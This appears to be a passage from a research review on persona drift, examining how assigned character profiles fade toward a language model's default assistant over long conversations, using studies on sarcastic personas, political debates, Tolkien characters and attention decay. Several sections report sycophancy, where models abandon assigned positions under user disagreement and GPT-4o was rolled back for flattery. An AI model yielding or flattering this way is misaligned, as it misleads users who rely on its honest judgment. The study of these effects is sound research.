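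The villain results fit both possibilities. The high and moderate ADHD profiles lost equal proportions, which seems to fit the second better, although ADHD traits don't oppose the assistant's values the way selfishness does.

The initial shortfall jumps between flawed heroes and egoists. If the same cause also drives later fading, egoists should fade nearly as fast as villains, and both should fade clearly faster than flawed heroes. If the rate of fading instead rises evenly across the levels, or doesn't rise at all, the first reply is a poor guide to how long a profile lasts.

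Jun and colleagues ran scenes of 6, 12, 18 and 24 turns with three models to compare well-known characters with newly invented ones. Portrayals of the well-known characters got worse in longer scenes, while those of the invented ones did not and often improved. The study did not compare moral and immoral characters in this way, which would show whether the gap between them widens with length.

Calculating the fraction of a profile that has been lost requires a baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide one for their fidelity scale by rating how well models without profiles matched the characters. These models scored poorly throughout the conversations. Yi and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of a villain profile remains at a score of 2.62, or how much more could be lost.

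If a study compares only heroes and villains whose first replies are equally faithful, its villains may be unusual. Models played Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive character from *Trainspotting*, with an average penalty of only 1.29, while the scheming Roger of Conté from *Alanna: The First Adventure* had a penalty of 3.84. A matched sample would contain many villains like Begbie and few schemers, so it could make villains look durable by leaving out the deceitful ones that models play worst. Keeping every character and reporting the initial shortfall and the later loss separately would be safer.

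## Erosion by kind of profile: tone, opposed values and non-assistant roles

Models play villains less fully than heroes from the first reply, but this doesn't show which kinds of profile fade fastest afterwards. Researchers have tested cold and sarcastic personas for fading over 100 turns and political partisans over whole debates, but a limited search found no long test of a warm or formal profile.

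### Cold and sarcastic personas

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) has the most direct evidence on tone. In 100-turn conversations with DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models, the researchers scored a sarcastic persona on harm, negative emotions and inappropriate communication, and a cold persona on empathy and on how human-like the model made itself sound.

Both personas weakened. The sarcastic one became less adversarial, especially in DeepSeek and GPT, and the cold one became warmer and more human-like in all three models. By turn 100 of the conversation, the cold persona had moved closer to the same model's default by 1.15 points in DeepSeek (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.29), 0.73 in GPT (0.63 to 0.83) and 0.69 in Gemini (0.60 to 0.78).

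These figures give the change in points, not the fraction lost, so DeepSeek's may be larger only because its cold persona started further from the default. The study could run only two non-default personas, cold and sarcastic. Both are far from a default that OpenAI describes as warm and empathetic, so the study can show that distant tones regress but can't show that closer ones last.

The results probably apply to a blunt profile to some extent, since it also removes the default assistant's softening. But a blunt reply can still be kind, so a model could regain its warmth and stay just as blunt.

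### A complaint about flowery prose

In an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Personality drift even with multiple memories and instructions*, a user complains that GPT-4o keeps going back to flowery, overly expressive replies despite several instructions and saved memories telling it to be objective. This is an anecdote without a transcript, and the cause could be truncation or a vague instruction.

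It still counts against the idea that small changes of style are safe from erosion. A request for plain prose involves no new values or fictional identity, and most people would call it a minor adjustment.

A defender of the claim could answer that plain prose was a large change for this particular model. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI once rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it was overly flattering. If the user was talking to a version like that, the requested style was further from the default than it sounds. That may be right, but it supports the claim only if somebody measures the distance before the profile fades. Otherwise any profile that fades can be called distant afterwards, and no result could count against the claim.

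### An agreeable character and an antagonistic one

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, compared a personality close to the default assistant with one far from it. They told GPT-3.5 to be either a "creative" character, who was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, or an "analytical" one, who was introverted, antagonistic, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. Each character filled in a Big Five questionnaire, wrote a personal story of about 800 words, and filled in the questionnaire again. In a second condition, the model first read a story by a character of the other type.

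| Trait | Analytical, before writing | After writing alone | After reading a creative partner's story and writing | Creative, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 15 | 17 | 17 | 35 |
| Agreeableness | 11 | 21 | 18 | 41 |
| Conscientiousness | 18 | 32 | 26 | 37 |
| Neuroticism | 13 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Openness | 15 | 29 | 22 | 47 |

(The creative scores changed by a point at most.)

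One story made the antagonistic character much more agreeable and conscientious, while the agreeable one didn't change. The partner doesn't seem to be the cause, because the analytical character moved less on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness after reading a creative partner's story than after writing alone. Imitation should have made it move more.

This looks like a distant profile returning to a friendly, diligent default. However, Frisch and Giulianelli didn't test a model without a profile, so they can't show that the analytical character was moving toward the default. The story could also have caused the change. If the character wrote about learning to trust people, its answers to the second questionnaire may reflect the story's ending.

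The neuroticism scores suggest that the creative profile looked stable partly because it had little neuroticism to lose. Its prompt asked for a neurotic character, but before the story began it scored only 16 on an eight-question scale that runs from 8 to 40, three points above the character told to be emotionally stable. Neuroticism is also the requested trait that fits a calm assistant worst.

The creative character looked stable on the questionnaire but was the less stable of the two in its stories. A simple classifier that counted types of words could tell the two characters apart 98.5% of the time when they wrote alone, but only 66% of the time when they had read each other's stories, where guessing would give about 50%. The creative character's language had changed more, perhaps because a character who is open to experience adapts to others. The ADHD profiles showed a similar mismatch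 between self-report and text.

The experiment tested one old model on a single writing task, so it is weak evidence about long conversations. It is still a good reason to distrust any ranking of profiles based only on questionnaires.

### Giving up a position under pressure

A contrarian has to keep disagreeing with someone who objects. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this in the debate part of their benchmark, SYCON-Bench. They assigned each model a position on 100 topics, chosen to be less polarised than most. After the model's first argument, the user sent the same message four times, disagreeing without giving a reason and asking for the model's thoughts again.

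GPT-4o judged whether each reply still supported the position, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 98.4% of a sample. The main score, turn of flip, is in effect the average number of replies before the model first leaves its position, up to five.

Scores ranged from 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4.97 for o3-mini. Larger Qwen models scored much higher, with 3.65 for the 14B model and 4.90 for the 72B model. The 7B model also changed sides an average of 2.63 times per debate, compared with 0.02 for the 72B model.

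The 7B model's low score is partly due to first replies that did not support the assigned position. Of the first replies that did support it, 14.52% were followed by a second reply that still did. With at most 100 debates, that percentage must be 9 out of 62, so about 38 first replies missed the position before the user objected. The other 53 failures came after a single objection.

The judge's labels also hide some changes. A neutral reply counts as leaving the position, the same as a full reversal. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark of the same tendency, points out that one label per reply misses a model that gradually concedes points without changing sides. The test is also short, at five turns, whereas *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 and writes each challenge in response to the model's previous reply.

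### Yielding to a user and returning to the default

A model that abandons its assigned position under pressure may have adopted the user's view rather than returned to its default. The user's view could even be further from the default than the position the model gave up. Researchers can tell which happened by varying both the assigned position and what the user says.

| Assigned position | User | A model that yields to the user | A model that returns to its default |
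|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model's own leaning | Disagrees | Gives it up | Keeps it |
| Opposes the model's own leaning | Agrees | Keeps it | Gives it up |
| Opposes the model's own leaning | Disagrees | Gives it up | Gives it up |

SYCON-Bench includes only users who disagree and doesn't measure the model's own leaning on each topic. Its results therefore mix the first and third rows, so a low turn of flip (an early change of stance) can't be read as regression. The second row is regression without pressure, which Liscio and colleagues saw when instructions faded even though the user agreed with those instructions.

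If agreeing with people is part of the default character, a contrarian profile that yields to the user is hard to tell apart from one that returns to the default, because both end up agreeing. Hong and colleagues have some evidence that post-training makes models more likely to yield. After one objection, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position in 94% of cases and the post-trained version in 45%. However, base models tended to repeat the same text from the second turn on, so some of that firmness is just repetition. In the largest Qwen model, the post-trained version was firmer than the base version.

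Telling a model to argue may not help either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 finding by Baltaji and colleagues that instructions encouraging debate made personas less stable when several models worked together.

### Partisans and the model's own politics

Political opinions are closer to values than tone is. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) simulated debates between a Republican and a Democrat on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A language model wrote life stories for 40 characters from each party. A third participant, the Default agent, was told only "You are an American", and its answers represented the model's own leaning.

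Every participant rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation history, so no participant could copy another's score or its own earlier one. They ran each debate 40 times with different characters. The main results come from GPT-3.5, and two smaller open models behaved similarly.

The Default agent's ratings stayed steady while the partisan agents' ratings moved towards them. On every topic except immigration, the Default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republican agent's ratings shifted the most. When the Default agent took neither side, both partisan agents moved towards the middle. Most of the change came in the first round, with little after the third.

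Taubenfeld and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The partisans moved in the same direction when the Default agent was absent, so copying it does not explain the shift. Nor does a Republican giving way to the Democrat, because two Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate. By contrast, in a comparable study of British voters, people who discussed policy with others from their own side became more polarised.

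### Moving the default and watching the partisans

These results don't prove that the model's leaning caused the movement. The partisans may have drifted towards the middle of the scale, or towards whatever sounds reasonable in a debate, and the default may have happened to be in the same place. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this by changing the default.

They first asked a Republican character 100 neutrally worded political questions and collected 20 answers to each. They trained Mistral 7B on these 2,000 answers, which took less than ten minutes. The training changed the model's own politics. In the debate on racism, the Default agent's final rating of the problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much of the model the training could alter. They then repeated the debates with the retrained model and the original life stories.

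Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Republican starts at 3 and the Democrat at 9, and retraining moves the default from 8 to 4. Two explanations that are hard to separate in the original debates would then lead to different predictions.

| What draws the partisans | Original model, default at 8 | Retrained model, default at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of the scale | Both move towards 5 | Both move towards 5 |
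| The model's own leaning | The Republican moves most | The Democrat moves most |

The instructions, topics and format are the same in both columns, so if the partisans shift in a new direction, the change in the model must be responsible. Training in the opposite direction is a further check, because if retraining only made the model worse at playing a role, the Republican and Democratic versions should produce similar results.

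When the default changed, the partisan profiles shifted toward the new one. With the Republican version, ratings fell on climate change and rose on illegal immigration, as expected of Republican views, and the Democratic version reversed this. This is stronger evidence for regression than any comparison with a fixed default, including the one with eight fictional characters, because it shows that changing the default also changes where the profiles drift.

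However, the retrained model's ratings shifted for all three participants, and a model trained on Republican answers may write a less committed Democrat from the first reply. That would be an initial shortfall rather than erosion. To show that the training changed the erosion, one would need to measure how much each partisan moved from its first rating and compare that movement before and after training.

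Taubenfeld and colleagues accept that the self-reported ratings may not fully capture what the characters said in the debate. The Default agent's instruction, "You are an American", is also a sort of persona, so the agent is not quite the assistant that users normally chat with.

The debates support only the absolute version of the claim about distance, since the Republican was usually further from the default and moved more. The paper shows the partisans' ratings as curves, so calculating the fractions would mean reading values off the graphs or rerunning the debates.

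The models are old, and the search for replications on newer ones was incomplete. The debates in *Attractor States* are the closest recent counterpart, but they did not involve retraining the models and can't separate the influence of the default assistant from that of the debate partner.

The retraining also suggests that training a profile into the model could stop it from fading, because the profile becomes the default. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, however, the versions with the largest political shift under ordinary training did worst on general knowledge (48.6%, compared with 59.0% originally). Adding a stage of preference training moved the racism rating further, to 0.4, and lowered the knowledge score by only two points.

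### The values of Tolkien's characters

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues measured values directly in *Stick to your Role!* (2024), using a 40-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which include benevolence, power, tradition and security. Each item describes a person, and the model rates how similar that person is to the character it is playing.

The models played 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's books, from Gandalf to Sauron. A second copy of the model acted as a human user and chatted with the character about one of five harmless subjects, such as grammar, chess or a joke. The researchers then asked each item of the questionnaire separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

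Their main score is rank-order stability. For each value, they ranked the 60 characters after a chat about grammar and again after a chat about chess, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is high if the characters mostly keep their order, for example if Gandalf is more benevolent than Sauron after both chats. Mixtral 8x7B was the most stable of the 21 models, so they tested it in longer conversations. Its correlation fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, and barely changed over the last eight messages.

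At the same time, each character's own order of values stayed consistent across conversation topics. These two results are compatible if the characters were becoming alike. If every character, including Sauron, came to rank benevolence first and power last, each would have a stable order of values, but the small remaining differences between them would depend mostly on chance and the topic.

To see how the characters' values were shifting, Kovač and colleagues gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation, and compared its answers with the characters'. The longer the conversation, the more the characters' values resembled those of the model without a persona. For a value questionnaire, this is good evidence of regression toward the default.

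The baseline comes from a different turn, but this matters less here than it might, because Mixtral without a persona ranked values in much the same order after chats on different subjects (a correlation of 0.84), at every length tested. However, a shift that affected all subjects equally would not lower that correlation.

The fall from 0.42 to 0.16 is not a fraction lost, because a correlation isn't a distance. A rough conversion is possible. If characters differ from each other with variance s², and chance and subject add a variance of e² to each score, then the correlation is about

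r = s² / (s² + e²)

so that s²/e² = r / (1 − r). This ratio falls from 0.72 to 0.19. If e² stayed the same, the typical difference between characters, s, shrank to √(0.19 / 0.72), or about half of what it was. The real loss is probably smaller. In another analysis the different subjects pulled the rankings in different directions as the chats got longer, which would raise e² and lower the correlation even if the characters kept their differences.

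Kovač and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the characters into positive, neutral and negative groups, so their data could show whether distance from the default assistant affects erosion. After short chats, the three groups gave clearly different answers, with the neutral characters in between. But the long-conversation results combine all 60 characters, so they don't show whether negative characters such as Sauron lost a larger share of their values than positive ones such as Gandalf.

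A character's actions also don't always match the values it reports. In a separate test after short chats, the characters met a beggar and chose how many silver coins to give. More benevolent characters gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral. A profile could therefore fade on the questionnaire while the character's choices stayed the same, or the reverse.

The single-value experiment by Kim and colleagues still comes closest to directly testing a profile that is openly opposed to the assistant's values. The debates and the Tolkien test don't isolate such a profile, because the partisans hold views that millions of people share and the villains are mixed in with the heroes.

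### Professional, human and fictional roles

A lawyer is presumably closest to the assistant, an ordinary commuter further away and a ghost furthest. Lu and colleagues found roughly this order on the Assistant Axis, but they compared roles along it for only two turns, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues used only fictional characters. None of the studies discussed so far tests a professional, a human and a fictional role and puts each through the same long conversation, though no dedicated search has been made for such a study.

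Kovač and colleagues come closest, since they also tested 50 real people, among them Albert Einstein, Rosa Parks and Joseph Stalin.

After three messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability was 0.50 for the real people and 0.43 for the Tolkien characters. The difference was larger for Qwen-72B, at 0.46 for the real people and 0.24 for the characters.

This fits the idea that human roles hold better than fantastical ones, but other explanations are just as plausible. A group whose members differ more will have more stable rankings even if the models play each member equally well, and the real people range from Mother Teresa to Stalin. The models may also have read more about the real people than about the Tolkien characters. The researchers ran the longer conversations only with the Tolkien characters, so their comparison of the two groups measures how well each held up across subjects, not how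 fast either faded.

The loss of a professional role is hard to detect. If a model playing a tax lawyer returns to its default after 30 turns, it will still answer tax questions carefully and politely, so the role would seem to last. A fair test would need questions that a lawyer and the assistant would answer differently, such as where they trained or what they did last weekend.

### The evidence side by side

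The losses below are measured on different scales, so they can't be ranked. Only a study that follows closer and more distant profiles under the same conditions can test whether distance from the default assistant affects how fast a profile fades. The last column shows which studies did this. The graded ADHD profiles are included for comparison.

| Kind of profile | Evidence | Measured loss | Closer and more distant profiles compared within one study? |
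|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer, more formal | No long test found in a limited search | – | – |
| Plainer style | Forum complaint about GPT-4o | None measured | No |
| Cold, sarcastic | *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, 100 turns | Cold persona 0.69 to 1.15 points closer to the default | No, both are distant |
| Agreeable or antagonistic character | Frisch and Giulianelli, one writing task | Agreeableness unchanged in one, up from 11 to 21 in the other | Yes, but without a no-profile baseline |
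| Contrarian | Hong and colleagues, assigned positions over five turns | Position held for 0.83 to 4.97 replies, depending on the model | No, and yielding is mixed with regression |
| Political opinions | Taubenfeld and colleagues, debates of several rounds | Partisans moved towards the model's leaning; shown as curves | Yes, but only in points |
| Opposed values | Kim and colleagues, 100 questions | Rejection of benevolence faded slightly faster than support for it | Yes, for one value and without a no-profile baseline |
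| Values of fictional characters | Kovač and colleagues, up to 43 messages | Rank-order stability down from 0.42 to about 0.16 | No, heroes and villains are combined |
| Fictional roles | Luz de Araujo and colleagues, over 100 rounds | 41% fewer patterns distinguishing characters from the baseline | No, the main results average the characters |
| One trait set at two strengths | Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 18 turns | About 24% of the gap at both strengths | Yes |

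## Why a distant profile might fade sooner

Whether distance should affect fading depends on what causes it. The profile's instruction may lose influence as more text follows it, post-training may pull the model back towards the default assistant, or the model may imitate its own earlier lapses. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about distant profiles, and all three causes could operate in the same conversation.

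### Attention decay

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For every token the model processes, each of its attention heads (small components that work in parallel) divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. The system prompt has a fixed length while the conversation keeps growing, so the prompt's share of the weight tends to shrink. If a head spread its weight evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by n tokens of conversation would get a share of

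P / (P + n)

A 50-token prompt would get half the weight after 50 tokens of conversation and 5% after 950.

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed that this decay makes profiles fade. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, one as the user and one as the agent. Then, for each round, they replaced the user's message with a fixed question and regenerated the agent's answer. A short program scored that answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the score was the probability that the answer was in French. The 100 prompts covered languages, answer formats, facts to remember, characters and multiple-choice answers, so most had little to do with values.

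Over 200 conversations, the agent gradually stopped following its own prompt within eight rounds and began to follow the user's. Its profile also faded when the user had no profile.

The researchers then tracked the prompt's share of attention in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. In the one attention head they plotted, the share stayed almost level while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention decay and fading occur together. The plot also covers just 12 conversations, and they had observed the fading in a different model.

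Their remedy, split-softmax, gives the prompt more weight while the model writes. If π is the prompt's current share, the new weights are

prompt tokens: old weight × π^k / π

other tokens: old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

where k lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller k means a stronger correction. The weights still add up to 1. With k = 0.5, a fall in the prompt's share from 0.36 to 0.09 becomes a fall from 0.6 to 0.3, so the prompt loses half its share instead of three quarters.

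For the same loss of general knowledge, split-softmax kept the agent to its prompt at least as well as two alternatives. One of these, repeating the system prompt, worked better late in the conversation, while split-softmax worked better early on. The comparison used only five personas, and it can't establish why fading happens, since the extra attention split-softmax gives the prompt could help whatever the cause.

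### Later evidence on attention

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran a more direct test. It gives a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, so any difference that remains in the model's internal activity must come from the prompt. In trained models, beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to

t^(−a), with a between about 0.55 and 0.7

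where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At a = 0.6, every doubling of the text removes about a third of the influence the prompt still has, so much of the loss comes early.

Xiang then increased the attention to the prompt to offset its shrinking share. In a late layer of one small model, this reduced a from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost to a stretch of ordinary text reduced it only to 0.53. This is better causal evidence than the 2024 plot. Xiang also found that raw attention weights are a poor guide to influence, which casts some doubt on that plot. Trained models put a lot of weight on tokens, such as the first one, that carry no particular information about the prompt.

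The most relevant result for distance is that two unrelated sentences faded at almost the same rate as two sentences that differed by a single word (a = 0.70 and 0.69 in that layer). A bigger difference between prompts gave the prompt more influence to begin with but did not change how fast that influence faded. (Paraphrases faded more slowly, at 0.59, so the kind of difference may matter a little.)

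Attention decay alone therefore predicts equal proportional loss, the pattern that the high and moderate ADHD profiles followed.

Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those used to measure decay had no assistant training. The one multi-turn test used a chat model told to answer only in French. Over eight turns, its share of French fell from 90% to between 81% and 87%. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction kept that share at 90% or more in the last three turns. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so Xiang treats this as a trend.

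Prompt length could distort a comparison between near and distant profiles. A warm assistant profile may take one line to describe, while a ship's captain profile may take a page of biography. Under the even-attention formula, a 500-token prompt would have 34% of the weight after 950 tokens of conversation, compared with 5% for a 50-token prompt. The captain profile could then last longer because its prompt was longer, so a fair test needs prompts of equal length.

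### The pull of the trained assistant

Attention decay affects all instructions alike, but post-training makes some harder to follow than others. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* that post-training leaves models with a strong tendency to be helpful, articulate and knowledgeable, which a system prompt may be too weak to overcome. For example, a model told to be a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron to the degree.

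They measured how much extra force a prompt needs, using contrastive decoding. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score. The method calculates the scores twice, once with the target prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and pushes them further apart:

new score = target score + α × (target score − default score)

An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged. In an invented example, the six-year-old has two ways to say how hot iron must get to melt.

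| Candidate | Default score | Target score | New score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,538" | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| "very" | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The child's prompt has already moved both scores in the right direction, but "1,538" still has the higher score. Doubling the prompt's contribution puts "very" ahead. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "very" would rise from 27% to 95%.

Dong and colleagues tested five open models on five tasks. The results for Qwen-2.5-14B are typical of the trade-offs.

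| Task | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow formatting rules (strict accuracy) | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Refuse questions outside an assigned subject | 33.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Adopt a persona from one statement (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Play a student who is bad at maths (correct answers; lower is better) | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Write for a given age (error in school grades) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

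Formatting tasks, which hardly conflict with being a good assistant, worked best with an amplification strength (α) between 0.5 and 1. Tasks that oppose the assistant's training needed values between 1 and 2. Dong and colleagues conclude that the more a request conflicts with the default, the more amplification it needs. This is good evidence of a penalty for distance from the default, though the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, strong amplification tends to garble text, which would hurt a formatting test first.

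Amplification also has drawbacks for the profile. At α = 2, the same model's accuracy when playing a student who is good at maths fell from 92.5% to 75.5%. All five models also refused more questions within their assigned subject, although the paper describes their acceptance of these questions as stable. Replacing the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour largely avoided this.

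These are single replies, so they measure the initial shortfall. The pull can cause erosion as well only if it grows or the support for the profile shrinks.

The 2024 experiments hint at which it is. Li and colleagues also tested classifier-free guidance, which is nearly the same as contrastive decoding but compares the target prompt with no system prompt. It worked very well in the first round, but the effect did not last over longer conversations. This is what one would expect if the prompt's contribution shrinks, because a contribution that loses 5% per turn still loses 5% per turn after it is doubled.

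*Attractor States* relays a stronger version of the idea, that a model without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. But this pull can't be overwhelming in every setting, because Lu and colleagues saw models leave the assistant range in therapy and philosophy conversations without a system prompt directing them to.

### Self-conditioning

Once a blunt model softens one reply, that reply becomes part of its context and may make it more likely to soften the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) called this effect self-conditioning and tested it with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave it one word per turn and had it keep a running total. They then rewrote its earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong.

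The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone also lowers it. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns but were no less sensitive to errors in their history. Earlier errors did not affect models that reason before answering.

Editing the history has smaller effects in more realistic tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and generated the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller subset it rose by 0.069, and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated the placeholder to match the length of the original replies, so a shorter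 history doesn't explain the improvement.

The influence was also uneven. Almost two thirds of the 237 conversations that had gone badly contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result, but most replies made no difference when removed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly found that models often did about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing them partly restored performance in multi-turn maths.

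All of these studies score task performance, and a polite reply from a blunt persona may not spread the way a wrong sum does. Xiang studied language, which is closer to a profile. When small models wrote freely, a simple classifier could still detect the prompt's language in their text after 512 tokens, with 81% to 84% accuracy, but could no longer detect the prompt's details or genre. Inside the model, the trace of the prompt's language faded much as other traces did, so the language seems to have lasted because each new word followed text already in that language. Qwen did switch languages in 4 to 11 of every 32 texts, mostly to Chinese, its dominant language. The test used only three scenes, but it shows how earlier text can preserve a profile as well as erode it.

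Other evidence suggests that an in-character history isn't always enough to maintain a persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that returned to their default identity after losing the system-level prompt, even though the persona was still in the conversation history.

*ContextEcho* also gives reasons to doubt that self-conditioning explains persona changes in general. Some reasoning models drifted strongly and others weakly, whereas reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect in the arithmetic test. Replacing the long history with a summary also did not reliably reset the drift. However, those models had no custom profile, and a summary can preserve some of the original style.

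If self-conditioning does apply to profiles, distant ones should lose a larger fraction, because they start with more lapses to copy. Suppose the chance that the next reply sounds like the default assistant is

b + 0.5 × (share of earlier replies that did)

where b is the chance in the first reply. Over a long conversation, the expected share of such replies approaches 2b. The figures below are invented.

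| | In character at first | In character in the long run | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near profile, b = 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Distant profile, b = 0.30 | 70% | 40% | 43% |

The model copies its earlier lapses to the same degree under both profiles, and the instruction never loses influence. The distant profile's larger initial shortfall is enough to make it fade more.

### A threshold model

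Attention decay and the pull of training could also work together. Chu and colleagues suggest something similar but don't test it. They write that recent text outweighs a much earlier instruction and the model's general tendencies take over.

As an illustration, suppose every profile starts with 6 units of support from its prompt and loses 5% of that support per turn. Each profile also has a distance penalty, the support it needs to overcome the default. The profile fails at the first turn t for which

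6 × 0.95^t < penalty

Support for both profiles decays at the same rate, but a distant profile with a penalty of 4 fails at turn 8, when support falls to 3.98, while a near profile with a penalty of 1 lasts until turn 35, when support falls just below 1. A profile with a penalty above 6 never takes hold, much as Claude Sonnet 4 refused to be selfish.

The numbers are arbitrary, and so is the constant 5% loss. With Xiang's slower curve at a = 0.6, a profile with four times the penalty would fail about ten times sooner, instead of a fixed number of turns sooner. Support might also stop falling. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its tests and that reminders reduced it. If support fell from 6 towards a floor of 2, with the part above the floor shrinking by 5% per turn, the distant profile would fail at turn 14 and the near one would never fail, which would be the strongest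 form of the claim that distant profiles fade sooner.

A real model chooses between words by probability, so the threshold needn't be sharp. If support and penalty are measured in the same units as the model's scores, the chance of an in-character choice is

1 / (1 + e^(penalty − support))

| Turn | Support | Distant profile, penalty 4 | Near profile, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 88% | 99% |
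| 8 | 4.0 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 14% | 76% |
| 35 | 1.0 | 5% | 50% |

With no support, the chances would be 2% for the distant profile and 27% for the near one. By turn 8, the distant profile has lost about 45% of its gap over its baseline, and the near profile has lost about 6%.

So the same loss of support can produce equal or unequal fractions, depending on what a study scores. A rating of how scattered someone's workday sounds can fall gradually as the prompt weakens, while a decision to keep money or give it away is closer to all-or-nothing. The equal losses in the ADHD studies may therefore not carry over to value profiles.

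### Observations that would separate the models

Under equal proportional loss, a reader stops noticing the near profile first, as in the opening section's example. Under the threshold model, the distant profile disappears first. Researchers could test these predictions with profiles at four or five distances, using prompts of equal length and the same user messages. They would have to estimate each penalty beforehand, for instance from the amplification a profile needs in its first reply, because a penalty estimated from the time of failure would fit any result.

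Individual conversations matter more than averages for this test. A profile should hold steady and then revert suddenly if there is a sharp threshold, but weaken a little at every turn if the loss is proportional. A sudden reversion would favour the threshold explanation, but it wouldn't show that the profile's distance from the default determined when it reverted. Recording the language model's word probabilities would also help, because a threshold predicts that in-character words become less likely for several turns before the replies visibly change.

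A stronger prompt should also prolong the distant profile by a larger proportion than the near one. Raising the starting support from 6 to 9 in the toy model delays both failures by about eight turns, from turn 8 to 16 for the distant profile and from turn 35 to 43 for the near one. The distant profile then lasts twice as long, while the near one lasts less than a quarter longer. Under equal proportional loss, a stronger prompt would increase the starting gap but not change the fraction lost at each turn.

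To test for self-conditioning, researchers could take a long conversation and replace the profiled model's replies with equally long ones from the unprofiled model, keeping the prompt and the user's messages. The next reply should move closer to the default if self-conditioning causes the fading, but change little if attention decay does, because the amount of text after the prompt is the same. If self-conditioning is the cause, replacing the faded replies with fully in-character ones should also restore part of the profile. Repeating the test at several distances from the default would show whether distant profiles depend more on the model's earlier replies.

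## Whether erosion is gradual or abrupt

Suppose 100 conversations start with a fully blunt assistant, and each has a 5% chance per turn of losing all its bluntness at once. After 10 turns, about 60 are still fully blunt (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and about 40 are not blunt at all. The average score falls smoothly to about 60% of its starting value. If every conversation instead lost 5% of its remaining bluntness per turn, the average would follow the same curve.

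Most of the evidence on fading is averages like this, including the smooth declines of fictional characters over 100 rounds and of the ADHD profiles over 18 turns. These averages can't show whether a user would see the assistant soften gradually or change suddenly from one reply to the next. Knowing which happens would also help identify the cause, since the threshold model allows sudden failures, while plain attention decay predicts a slow weakening.

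### Telling a fade from a switch

Gradual and abrupt erosion look different when conversations are examined separately. In this example, the score starts at 100 and measurement is perfect.

| | Every conversation fades by 5% per turn | Each conversation has a 5% chance per turn of dropping the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Average at turn 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Individual scores at turn 10 | All at 60 | About 60 conversations at 100, 40 at 0 |
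| Standard deviation at turn 10 | 0 | 49 |
| Conversations below half strength at turn 10 | None | 40 |
| Conversations below half strength at turn 14 | All | 51 |

At a given turn, a plot of the scores from individual conversations would have one peak if the profile fades gradually and two if each conversation switches abruptly. Two peaks can also appear when a study pools a stable model with one that fades quickly, so each model needs its own plot. A single peak doesn't rule out abrupt switching, because all the conversations might switch on the same turn.

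A change-point test looks for a break within one conversation. For the invented scores 10, 9, 10, 9, 3, 2, 3, 2, the best straight line has a total squared error of about 20, while two flat levels, 9.5 and then 2.5, have an error of 2. A proper test penalises the two-level description because it has an extra number to choose (the turn of the break), but here the penalty would be far too small to change the result.

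The test needs a stretch of normal behaviour before the break. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reasoning tasks in which accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before any detector had a baseline. Over 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while a measure of how stable its replies were rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A persona that reverted to the default early might look just as steady, so the score has to compare each reply with the requested profile as well as with the previous reply.

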